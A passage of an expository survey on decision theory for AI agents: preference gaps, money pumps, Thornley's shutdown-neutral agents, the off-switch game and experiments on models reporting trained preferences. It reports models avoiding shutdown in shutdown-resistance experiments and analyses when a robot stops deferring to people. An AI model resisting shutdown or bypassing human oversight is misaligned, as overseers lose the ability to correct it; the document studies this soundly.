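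Each of the other three policies matches a complete ranking of the jobs. For example, an assistant that ranked A+ above B and B above A would accept both swaps. Refusing both doesn't match any ranking that places A+ above A. So once the assistant has settled on a sensible policy, its choices look as if they came from complete preferences.

The same improvement is possible when the offers are less evenly balanced. Suppose the user offers A+ in only 40% of the sessions that start with B. The assistant can accept A+ whenever the user offers it and swap A for B in 40% of the sessions that start with A. The share of sessions ending in B stays at one half, while 20% of all sessions end in A+ instead of A.

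The improvement depends on knowing roughly which offers to expect. Suppose the assistant must choose between A and B without planning ahead. In half of the cases, choosing B would later give it the option of A+, and in the other half, choosing A would later give it the option of B+. If it always chooses A, it misses A+ in the first half, and if it always chooses B, it misses B+ in the second. Tossing a coin does equally well, so the assistant gains nothing here by settling on a ranking.

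The assistant's preferences also don't determine which of the three sensible policies it will adopt. It could accept every swap this month and refuse to give up A next month, when it faces a different mix of offers. An observer who fits a single utility function to one month's choices may predict the rest of that month's choices very well but the next month's badly. To find the gap in the assistant's preferences, the observer would have to apply the small-improvement test to whole policies, by letting the assistant choose a new policy several times and adding a small bonus to B some of those times.

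Unexpected offers can also make a gap look like a preference. Suppose an assistant chooses B over A, expecting no further offers, and is then offered A− in exchange for B. If it follows the rule about options it has turned down, it will always refuse. An observer who sees only this second choice would conclude that the assistant prefers B to A−, even though it could have chosen either if it had never turned down A. But if the assistant never ranks any debugging job against any translating job, unexpected offers can't remove all its freedom. It can always choose between the best debugging job and the best translating job it has been able to get. This freedom is limited in the running example, because a large enough bonus makes one kind of job better than the other.

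### How much competence requires

The policies above show that an agent can avoid these losses without complete preferences. Bales also doubts that a competent agent must avoid every such loss. The case for Avoidance is that people will work hard to make AGI capable, the least capable systems will drop out of use, and AI systems will help improve their successors. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, these pressures should push systems towards satisfying the axioms.

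Bales replies that the pressure may be weak. A flaw in an agent's preferences does harm only if someone exploits it or events happen to produce a series of choices that has the same effect. To exploit the flaw, someone has to know about it and be able to supply what the agent wants. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an agent from lies, threats or a rival that knows more about the stock market. Developers might gain more by teaching a system about finance than by removing the last inconsistencies from its preferences.

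Companies compete fiercely, yet their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Democracies face similar pressure from other countries, yet their governments' preferences can change at every election. Bales admits that these examples are only suggestive. A board is also weak evidence about an AI system that deals with thousands of strangers a day, some of whom may search methodically for a flaw.

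Satisfying the axioms may even be harder for more capable systems, because a system that distinguishes more finely between outcomes has more preferences to keep consistent. Bales cites a claim that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. This fits Ajayi and colleagues' finding that language models become unreliable when the options differ only slightly.

The exploitation argument fails outright for continuity. Suppose the assistant prefers A to B and B to W (the session that ends with no job done), but would take B for certain over any gamble between A and W, however unlikely W is. Let A− be worse than A but still better than B. The assistant then prefers A− for certain to a gamble that gives A with a 99.99% chance and W otherwise. It will give up the difference between A and A− to avoid a 0.01% risk of W, just as it would to avoid a 10% risk.

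The assistant gets something for its payment, so there is no guaranteed loss, though this may seem wasteful. Gustafsson also finds only something close to a money pump here. Bales thinks an AGI might have such preferences, for instance if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. He suggests a modeller could keep continuity as a simplifying assumption without claiming that trades support it.

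Avoiding losses by planning ahead also takes a lot of computation. With two options at each of 30 steps, there are more than a billion sequences of choices to compare. Bales concludes that a realistic system might come close to maximising expected utility only in situations it often meets, or where people are likely to exploit it. If developers create AGI by training, those situations would probably resemble the ones in its training. An agent with incomplete preferences faces the same limit if it relies on planning. Remembering which options it has turned down takes much less computation, but the agent needs foresight to guarantee that this never conflicts with its preferences.

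Even if AGI did maximise expected utility, we could predict very little from that alone, since any behaviour fits some utility function. Bales describes a utility function that adds 1 for each game of chess won, at any place or time. An agent with this function would have a reason to acquire resources and keep itself running, because both would help it win more games. It would have this reason because its goal is so broad, and an agent with complete preferences over narrower goals might not.

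### Gaps between shorter and longer runs

If an agent has a reason to keep itself running, it has a reason to resist being switched off. Thornley wants to prevent this by giving agents a particular preference gap. He aims for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem of Thornley's that shows why this is hard. The theorem is about an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or press the button itself. The agent has transitive preferences, works out what it would do later before acting now, and cares only about the results of interfering with the button. Given these and a few more technical conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without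 one to what it expects with one, and will reliably press the button if it has the opposite preference.

Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything that happens in a run from start to end. The agent prefers a two-hour run with more work done to a two-hour run with less, but has no preference between a two-hour run and a five-hour run.

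The agent's lack of preference between a two-hour run and any five-hour run has to be a gap in its preferences rather than indifference. If it were indifferent, then by transitivity it would also be indifferent between finishing one task in five hours and finishing two, so it would have no reason to do the second task.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave in this way by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. As Thorstad describes the experiments, an agent moves around a small grid for a limited number of steps and collects coins. It can also step on a button that makes the game last longer. One score, called Neutrality, measures how evenly the agent divides its choices among the possible lengths:

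Neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each of them half the time scores 1. An agent that chooses the longer game 90% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. The other score, Usefulness, measures how well the agent does in the time it has:

Usefulness = Σ P(l) × (average coins collected in a game of length l) / (best possible average in a game of length l).

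After training with a reward function designed for the purpose, the agents came close to the maximum on both scores. A high Neutrality score in a single grid would not distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. It would be better evidence of a gap if an agent kept choosing each length equally often as the longer game gained more coins, which is the pattern that indicates a gap in the small-improvement test. A fully neutral agent would do this however many coins the longer game offered.

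Thorstad objects that this makes the agents much less useful than you would expect from their scores. In his example, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets two coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and gets 1.5 on average. Both score 1 for Usefulness, because each collects as many coins as it can in the time available. If the long game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral agent would average 50.5.

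He compares the neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This person ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely, just as the neutral agent ignores its own influence over how long the game lasts. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their Usefulness score differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

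Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the extra coins give an ordinary agent its reason to resist shutdown. But the loss is harder to accept when the user wants the longer run. An agent that is neutral about how long it runs might abandon a five-hour job after two hours, even though nobody asked it to stop.

Thorstad also questions whether the theorem shows that shutdown is a serious problem, because the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request would give the agent evidence that carrying on might do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying and defying it. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat something it finds on a walk but drops it when told. This reply depends on the agent caring about people's wishes, so it gives little reassurance about a system whose preferences nobody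 has measured.

Experiments on whether language models resist shutdown have given mixed results. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rates fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models always complied once the instructions explained how to shut down. Much of the original resistance probably came from conflicting instructions, so it is weak evidence that the models preferred longer runs.

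The argument that planning closes gaps also challenges Thornley's proposal. Let A be a short run with one coin, A+ a short run with two coins, and B a long run. In the earlier table, an agent that accepts both swaps gets better results than one that refuses both. But accepting the first swap means lengthening some runs to improve the overall mix, which is the kind of interference with shutdown that the gap was supposed to prevent. The gap alone does not rule this out, though further restrictions on how the agent chooses may.

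The agent may not try to keep its gap, either. Bales describes an AGI with cyclic preferences that is training its successor. If the successor has transitive preferences, it will sometimes pay to swap an option for one the AGI likes less, so the AGI has a reason not to remove the cycle. An agent with a gap between A and B doesn't have this reason. If its successor came to prefer A and paid a little to swap B for it, the result would be A−, which the original agent doesn't rank below B. Developers who want a gap to last may therefore have to train the agent to preserve it.

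### What a modeller can assume

A modeller can reasonably assume that a competent agent will seldom end up with something it ranks below an option it knew it could have had, at least in situations like those it trained on. This assumption doesn't imply that the agent ranks every pair of options. It is safer to model the agent with a set of utility functions, its way of planning, and a record of what it has turned down. Within a single project, one utility function may predict the agent's choices as well as this fuller model does, but the modeller should test it again when the agent starts a new project or faces a different mix of offers.

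An observer can check how a particular assistant handles gaps in its preferences by offering it a choice between B and A− in two settings. In one, these are the only options it ever sees. In the other, it has just given up A for B, and it knew from the start that it would then be offered A−.

| B or A− as the only options | B or A− after giving up A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses each about half the time | Always keeps B | A gap, with a policy that prevents the loss |
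| Chooses each about half the time | Takes A− about half the time | A gap or noise, with no protection against the loss |
| Always chooses B | Always keeps B | A preference for B, or a fixed rule for hard choices |

The observer can then improve A− slightly to help separate a gap from noise, as in single choices. With a language model, the observer also needs a control for the second setting, because the model may keep B only to stay consistent with what it has just written. In the control, the assistant could first give up an unrelated job that it ranks below both B and A−. If it then keeps B just as reliably, its memory of A does not explain the result.

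## Deciding when the agent is unsure of its own utility function

An AI assistant may prefer debugging to translating without knowing it. It can't act on a ranking it doesn't know, so it needs a rule for choosing when it is unsure of its own utility function. It doesn't need a set of utility functions to represent missing comparisons, because its preferences are complete.

### Averaging over possible utility functions

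Schulz (2020), in *Uncertain preferences in rational decision*, argues that an agent can reasonably be unsure what it prefers, and that this uncertainty should affect its decisions in the same way as uncertainty about the world. One of his arguments concerns gradual change. Suppose an agent clearly prefers debugging to translating at first and clearly prefers translating at the end, and its preference shifts in steps too small to notice. At some point in between, it would be unreasonable for the agent to feel sure which job it prefers. Another of his arguments is that if a preference depends partly on how an agent would choose in situations it has never faced, the agent can be unsure of its preferences because it can be unsure how it would choose.

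Some mental states may be harder to get wrong than others, and perhaps a person can't be mistaken about feeling cold. A preference between two jobs is less like a sensation, because it also concerns what the agent would do. The view that people partly create their desires by interpreting them, which Schulz connects with the philosopher Charles Taylor, raises a more serious difficulty. If this view is right, an agent that concludes it prefers translating may be making this true rather than discovering it.

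Peterson, in *Indeterminate preferences*, also doubts that agents always know their preferences and are disposed to act on them. He represents an indeterminate preference by the probabilities the agent assigns to its own choices. Schulz's probabilities are about what the agent prefers, which can differ from what it chooses. For example, an assistant whose instructions require it to debug may be certain that it will debug and still be unsure whether it would prefer to translate.

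Schulz's rule takes the expected utility of an act under each possible utility function and averages the results:

V(f) = P(u₁)EU₁(f) + P(u₂)EU₂(f) + …,

where P(u₁) is the probability that u₁ is the agent's own utility function, and EU₁(f) is the expected utility of act f according to u₁. Take the two functions that represented the assistant's preference gap, but suppose that only one of them is really the assistant's:

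| | Probability | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 60% | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| u₂ | 40% | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The assistant should choose debugging (A) over translating (B). Here the rule favors the option the assistant most likely prefers, but it doesn't always do so. Schulz discusses Katherine, who is deciding whether to have another child and thinks she probably wants one. Suppose that if she does want a child, she wants one only slightly, and that if she doesn't, she is strongly against having one. Then the risk of having a child she doesn't want could outweigh the higher probability that she wants one.

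Schulz suggests that a long-run argument might support the rule, because an agent that uses it many times should get an average result close to the expected value. This works if the agent faces many unrelated questions about its tastes, but not if it faces the same question repeatedly. If u₂ is the assistant's real utility function, debugging is worth 0 to it in every session, so its average over a hundred sessions is still 0 rather than 0.6.

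### Finding a common scale

Doubling every number in u₂ leaves the average value of debugging at 0.6 but raises that of translating to 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, so the assistant should now choose translating. Any factor above 1.5 reverses the decision in the same way. But this rescaling doesn't change the preferences u₂ represents, so the decision depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

Philosophers know this problem from the study of moral uncertainty, where a person divides their belief among several moral theories, each with its own unit of value. One simple solution is to rescale every function so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. But the result then depends on which outcomes are on the list. Suppose the observer adds a large research project that is worth 10 on u₁ and 0.5 on u₂. After rescaling, debugging is worth only 0.1 on u₁, while u₂ is unchanged. The averages become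 0.06 for debugging and 0.4 for translating, so the assistant switches to translating even if nobody offers it the project. Rescaling also assumes that the agent has the same amount at stake whichever function is its own, which Katherine may doubt.

Schulz's own answer largely follows the philosopher Jacob Ross, who used attitudes that come in degrees, such as disappointment. Suppose the assistant should be twice as disappointed to lose a debugging job if u₁ is its real utility function as it should be to lose a translation job if u₂ is. The utility gap between the two jobs should then be twice as large on u₁ as on u₂. This helps only if the agent can compare the two disappointments without first comparing the utilities.

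Schulz also offers a less committal reply. An agent that is unsure whether it prefers something greatly or slightly is still evaluating its options from a single standpoint, so it probably has one underlying scale in mind. In the example, the bonus of extra computing time could provide that scale. The bonus adds 0.2 on both functions, and if the assistant is sure how much it values the time, doubling u₂ alone is no longer allowed, because the bonus would then be worth 0.4 on u₂ and 0.2 on u₁. But an agent may have nothing whose value stays fixed. Having another child could change how much Katherine values money, sleep and free time at once.

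Tarsney (2017) bases the comparison on the content of the rival theories, including what they assume about the nature of morality, instead of imposing a scale from outside. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against moral hedging*, gives a counter-example to maximising expected moral value and suggests that the rule fails because comparisons of value between moral theories have no meaning. His argument is about moral theories, so someone could accept it and still agree with Schulz that one agent's possible tastes share a scale.

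An observer can't recover the relative scale of the two utility functions from the assistant's choices. Probabilities of 60% and 40% with the original functions lead to the same choices as probabilities of 75% and 25% with u₂ doubled, since both weight the original u₁ and u₂ in a ratio of three to two. For the same reason, an agent's choices don't reveal its beliefs when its utilities can vary with the state of the world.

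### Using only the probability that one option is better

An agent could try to avoid the scale problem by ignoring how much better one option is than another. Nissan-Rozen (2011), in *Doing the best one can (while trying to do better)*, studies a theory of this kind. It is mainly about moral judgements, but he notes that the result also applies to an agent unsure of its own preferences. The theory has two conditions:

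1. Likelihood of Betterness. The agent prefers X to Y exactly when it thinks X is more likely to be better than Y than the other way round.
2. Expectation of Betterness. To find the probability that act f is better than act g, the agent ignores the states where they have the same outcome. In each remaining state, it takes the probability that f's outcome is better, and it averages these numbers, weighted by how likely the states are.

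Both conditions sound harmless. But suppose the assistant is certain that A is better than B and that B is better than W, the session with no job done. It has to choose between three gambles on a draw of one ticket from nine:

| Gamble | Tickets 1–4 | Tickets 5–7 | Tickets 8–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | B | B | B |
| Long shot | A | W | W |
| Mixed | B | A | W |

Safe has a better outcome than Long shot on five of the nine tickets, so the assistant prefers Safe. Long shot is better than Mixed on four of the seven tickets where they differ, and Mixed is better than Safe on three of the five where they differ. The assistant therefore prefers Safe to Long shot, Long shot to Mixed, and Mixed to Safe, even though it was certain of the ranking of the three outcomes.

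Nissan-Rozen proves that an agent can meet both conditions and Savage's axioms only if, for any three outcomes with X ≻ Y ≻ Z,

P(X better than Z) = P(X better than Y) + P(Y better than Z) − ½.

The assistant cannot be certain about all three comparisons, because the probability that A is better than W would then have to be 1 + 1 − ½, or 1.5. It could stay certain that A is better than W if it lowered each of the other two probabilities to 75%. Its choices would then fit utilities of 1 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.5 for W, and it would rank Mixed first, Safe second and Long shot last. But it would have to give up its certainty about those two comparisons just for consistency, with no new evidence that debugging might be worse than translating.

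Under the equation, the amount by which each probability exceeds 50% serves as the difference in utility between the two outcomes being compared. When the outcomes are ranked from worst to best, the differences between neighbours can add up to at most 50 percentage points. The probabilities for neighbouring pairs therefore can't all be above 67% with four outcomes, or above 55% with eleven.

In an earlier working paper, *Can an irrational agent reason himself to rationality?* (2010), Nissan-Rozen concludes that an agent with infinitely many alternatives must be indifferent between all but two of them. This seems stronger than the equation requires. An agent could be 75% sure of one comparison, 62.5% sure of the next, 56.25% sure of the next, and so on, because the margins above 50% (25, 12.5 and 6.25 points) never add up to more than 50 points. It would then strictly prefer one alternative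 in every pair. Still, it would have to be close to undecided about almost every neighbouring pair, however obvious the comparison.

Nissan-Rozen considers Expectation of Betterness a principle of rationality, but not Likelihood of Betterness. Rejecting Likelihood of Betterness bothers him in ethics, because even an ideal agent would sometimes have to act against what it thinks is probably right. It should bother someone choosing a job much less. Schulz's rule already allows a strong but unlikely preference to outweigh a weak but likely one. That rule requires the common scale, and Nissan-Rozen's result shows that counting probabilities alone is not a good substitute.

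### Learning a utility function by trying things

An agent that is unsure of its tastes can often learn more about them. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Adaptive Utility*, point out that the usual theory lets people revise their probabilities but not their utilities when they get new information. In their theory, the agent starts with a probability distribution over its possible utility functions. It makes a choice, compares the utility it gets with what it expected, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule.

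This can make it worth choosing an option that looks worse. Suppose the assistant will do two jobs in a row. It knows that debugging is worth 0.6 to it, while translating is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and one translation job will show which. The plans compare as follows:

| Plan | First job | Second job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug twice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Debug, then translate | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
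| Translate, then pick the better job | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

In the last plan, there is a 50% chance that the assistant finds translating worth 1 and does it again, and a 50% chance that it goes back to debugging, so the expected value of the second job is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Compared with debugging both times, trying translation first lowers the expected value of the first job by 0.1 and raises that of the second by 0.2. If there is only one job, the assistant should debug.

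Experience is rarely so clear. Suppose a translation job gives the right impression only 80% of the time. After a good impression, the assistant is 80% sure that it likes translating, so it translates again, with an expected utility of 0.8. After a bad one, it debugs. The second job therefore has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. Adding 0.5 for the first job gives 1.2, the same as debugging twice. If the impression is any less reliable, debugging twice has the higher expected utility.

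An observer who assumes the two jobs have fixed utilities would find this behaviour puzzling. In the example with clear experience, the assistant picks translating first and debugging straight afterwards half the time. Cyert and DeGroot note that choices inconsistent with any fixed utility function led other researchers to treat utility as random. But a learning agent's reversals follow a pattern. It tries the uncertain job early, while it can still use what it learns, and reverses its choices less often as it gains experience. Reversals caused by noise around a settled preference should continue at about the same rate. An observer studying a language model has to keep the jobs in one session or give the model a record of the earlier ones, since otherwise the model may have nothing to learn from.

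The theory also assumes that trying a job reveals a taste without changing it. If the assistant comes to like translating because it has done some, its initial probabilities were about a different utility function. Schulz's formula also ignores any influence of the agent's acts on its preferences, though he says versions of decision theory that allow for such influence could replace it.

### The utility function an observer would fit

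Suppose the assistant isn't learning anything for now and simply follows the averaging rule. An observer who offers it lotteries with stated odds will find that it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. To see why, write p(x) for the chance that a lottery gives outcome x. The lottery's value is

V = Σᵢ P(uᵢ) Σₓ p(x)uᵢ(x) = Σₓ p(x) [Σᵢ P(uᵢ)uᵢ(x)] = Σₓ p(x)ū(x),

where ū(x) is the average utility of x over all the possible functions. This is an ordinary expected utility with ū as the utility function. In the running example, the observer would find values of 0.8 for A+, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, or the same numbers on another scale.

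These numbers predict the assistant's choices, but they don't represent its hidden preferences. For example, debugging for certain and a lottery with an even chance of A+ or B are both worth 0.6 on average, so the assistant chooses as if it were indifferent between them. But the lottery is worth 0.6 under both utility functions, while debugging is worth 1 under u₁ and 0 under u₂. The assistant prefers debugging if its function is u₁ and the lottery if it is u₂, so it can be certain that it isn't indifferent even though it doesn't know which option it prefers.

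Some options would expose the difference. Suppose the observer offers "whichever job you turn out to prefer", and the assistant will find out before it starts. This option is worth 1 on both functions, so the assistant should be willing to give up as much as 0.4 in utility to have it instead of debugging. An assistant that really had utilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would give up nothing, because it would already know that it preferred debugging. Schulz cites a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good on the value of free information, which implies that the agent should find out first if it loses nothing by doing so and the answer could change its decision. The agent doesn't need a common scale for its possible utility functions to see this, since waiting is at least as good on every one of them.

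Adding probabilities to a set of utility functions changes the predicted choices. If the assistant gave u₁ and u₂ a 50% chance each, A and B would tie at 0.5, but A+ would be worth 0.7, so the assistant would always choose A+. In the small-improvement test, it would look exactly like an indifferent assistant, not one with a preference gap.

An assistant that is unsure of its utility function also responds to evidence differently from one with a preference gap. If a few translation jobs convince the unsure assistant that u₂ is its own function, it drops u₁ and chooses translating from then on. The assistant with a gap can't learn which function is its own, because both describe its preferences. This difference matters most when an unsure agent can't assign probabilities to its possible tastes, since it may leave the same options unranked as an agent with a gap until it gets evidence. An observer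 could let the assistant try both jobs and then repeat the small-improvement test. If it now ranks the jobs, it was probably ignorant of its preferences before, although Taylor's view allows that it formed a new preference during the trial. If it still doesn't rank them, either it has a gap or the trial was too short to teach it anything.

An agent can also be unsure whether it has a gap in its preferences. Horton and Ross, in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*, object that the leading theories can't handle an agent that gives some credence to an indeterminate view of what is valuable. They propose that an option is permissible if it maximises expected utility relative to some permissible preferences. For example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that its utility function is u₁ and a 70% chance that its taste is unsettled between u₁ and u₂. If it resolves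 the unsettled part in favour of u₁, debugging has the higher expected utility. If it resolves it in favour of u₂, translating has an expected utility of 0.7 and debugging 0.3. On this way of applying the proposal, it may choose either job. If it were 60% sure of u₁, debugging would have the higher expected utility in both cases, so translating would not be permissible.

### Deferring to a person whose utility is unknown

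The unknown utility function can also belong to someone other than the agent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this case to study when an AI system would let a person switch it off. Their model is called the off-switch game, and Benavoli and colleagues restate it more formally. In the game, a robot's only objective is to maximise a person's utility, but it is uncertain what that utility is. It can carry out a plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

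Suppose a robot's plan has a utility of 10 for a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and doing nothing has a utility of 0. Carrying out the plan has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person is rational and knows her own preferences, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The robot therefore does best by leaving the decision to her, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

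This conclusion doesn't depend on a common scale. If the bad case were worth −20 instead of −10, acting would be worth −2 and deferring would still be worth 6. A rational person picks the better of the two results whatever their utility function is, so deferring can't turn out worse than letting the robot decide alone.

People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e:

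| Chance of a mistake | Carry out the plan | Do nothing | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 1 |

More generally, if the robot thinks the plan is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e. Deferring is best when p is between e and 1 − e. If the person is wrong 10% of the time, the robot defers when its confidence is between 10% and 90%. Above 90%, it acts without asking because it expects the person's mistakes to do more harm than its own.

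The same reasoning explains Benavoli and colleagues' result that a robot certain of an error-prone person's utilities never does best by deferring to her. But uncertainty about her utilities isn't always enough to make it defer. In their work, the person's choices follow a random utility model, so she is more likely to make a mistake when the options are close in value. Suppose the noise in each option has a standard deviation of 10. If a plan is worth +10 or −10, she is wrong about 24% of the time, and the robot defers because deferring is worth 3.6 and acting is worth 2. If the plan is worth only +1 or −1, she is wrong about 47% of the time, and the robot acts without asking her because deferring is worth 0.13 and acting is worth 0.2.

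They also simulated 1,000 cases in which a robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's utilities never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and three methods of approximating that uncertainty gave similar results. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on a model, such as a neural network, that gives only point predictions. A network that also estimated its own uncertainty would avoid this objection if the estimate was accurate, but a robot that was 95% sure of a plan when it should be 70% sure would stop deferring too early.

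Even a small penalty for communication can stop a robot from deferring. If asking lowers the payoff by 1, deferring to a rational person in the original example is still worth 5. But a robot that is certain the plan is worth +10 gets 10 by acting and only 9 by asking, so it never defers, however rational the person is. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise the robot for sending them messages.

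The game assumes that the robot's only goal is the person's utility. An assistant unsure of its own utility function would have a reason to try both jobs before choosing. But this model gives it no reason to let a user choose for it, unless the user knows its tastes better than it does or its tastes include doing what the user wants.

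## Testing whether a trained model knows its own preferences

An assistant that averages over its possible utility functions will choose well only if the probabilities it assigns to them are roughly right. A theory that only describes the assistant's choices doesn't require the assistant to know its own preferences. Self-knowledge matters when a developer asks the assistant what it prefers instead of measuring its preferences, or when the assistant has to deliberate using its own beliefs about its preferences, as in Schulz's theory.

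Asking the assistant how much it values an outcome could be faster than measuring this from its choices. The lottery procedure takes about seven questions per outcome even when the answers contain no noise, and some choices, such as those in a long software project, take a lot of resources to stage. If the assistant could correctly report that translating is worth 0.7 to it on a scale from W to A+, one question would be enough.

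### How to set up the test

An experimenter can test self-knowledge in four steps:

1. Measure a preference through the model's choices. The experimenter may first train the preference into the model, so that its source is known.
2. Ask the model to report the preference in a separate conversation, where it can't see its earlier choices.
3. Compare the report with the measured choices. If the experimenter trained the preference in, the training may have only partly worked, so the intended preference is the wrong standard.
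4. Check how well someone could have guessed the preference without asking this model.

Suppose eight of ten assistants prefer debugging to translating, and all ten report that they prefer debugging. The reports are right 80% of the time, but they don't help identify which assistants prefer debugging. An assistant could answer correctly by using common sense, by repeating a statement about AI systems from its training data, or by giving the same answer as every similar model. The experimenter can rule out the first two explanations by training in randomly chosen preferences without ever stating them in the training data. To rule out the third, the experimenter also has to question other models.

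Even a report that passes these checks may not come from introspection. A system introspects when it reports on its own states using access to them that outside observers of its behaviour lack.

### Reports of preferences instilled by training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character faced one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the experimenters drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher value of

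u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the amount of attribute i on a common scale and wᵢ is its weight. The weights define a utility function, so a model that reports them correctly has reported its utility function for that kind of decision.

The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models 50 new decisions per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind the models' answers. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. In separate conversations, the experimenters asked the models ten times how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and averaged the answers. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini.

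Copies of the models without the training scored only 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so common sense and stored facts can't explain the result.

A correlation of 0.54 is still well below what a developer would need to predict individual choices. If the differences between options are spread evenly across the attributes, reported weights this accurate would predict roughly 68% of the model's choices, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Suppose Macbeth's learned weights are +80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, and the model reports +50 and −60. Both signs are right, but the reported weights can still predict the wrong choice. If one flat scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area, and another scores 0.5 and 0.1, the learned weights give them utilities of 40 and 36, so the model picks the first flat. The reported weights give −3 and 19, which predicts the second.

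Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models to report more accurately by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest figure they cite for people, about 0.80. The training also raised the correlations for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine for themselves, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The result for new characters is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's ideas about an unfamiliar character probably come from common sense, and another model might have guessed them equally well.

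Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to choose by certain weights may also have made it tend to state those weights, without any process that checks how it decides. The preferences also belonged to a character the model was playing, so the results may not carry over to preferences an assistant has in its ordinary role.

### When accurate reports emerge

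Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, which let them examine the networks themselves. They saved copies of the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, as its training went on:

| Training steps | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
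| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The early copy clearly had a preference that it couldn't report. Its choices followed the intended weights about as closely as GPT-4o's did, but its reports were much worse. The later copy reported well, although nobody had trained it to report. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose almost equally well but never learned to report accurately. The reports of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models were even negatively correlated with their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why.

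The early copy's reports may also have been inaccurate because these tests required an immediate reply. In the one training run where Atkinson and colleagues let the copies reason first, the reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout. A model that reasons could imagine several decisions, see which options it favours, and infer its weights from those choices, as an outside observer would.

They suspect that the model's reports depend on where in the network the information is stored. A language model processes text through a series of layers. Removing the trained changes layer by layer showed that the later copy relied on changes in layers about five or six before those the early copy relied on. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers gave much better reports than training all of them, while training only later layers gave reports that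 were useless or worse. If the network can report only information available in early enough layers, a preference stored in later layers could control its choices without appearing in its reports.

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a sign of accurate reporting that doesn't require checking the reports. They made 32 pairs of models, training each pair on one new character, with one model built on the early copy and the other on the later one. For every model, they estimated how much each trained part of the network contributed to choices and to reports. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't (1 would mean identical patterns). This suggests that accurate reports and choices partly share a cause, as we would expect if the report depends on the preference itself.

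The two groups' scores overlap, so we can't tell from the score whether a particular model's report is accurate. Every accurate model was also built on the later copy, so some of the difference could come from the extra training rather than from self-knowledge. Atkinson and colleagues partly address this by comparing 100 characters within the early copy alone. Characters with more accurate reports tended to have higher similarity, but the correlation was only about 0.20.

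### Whether a model can predict itself better than others can

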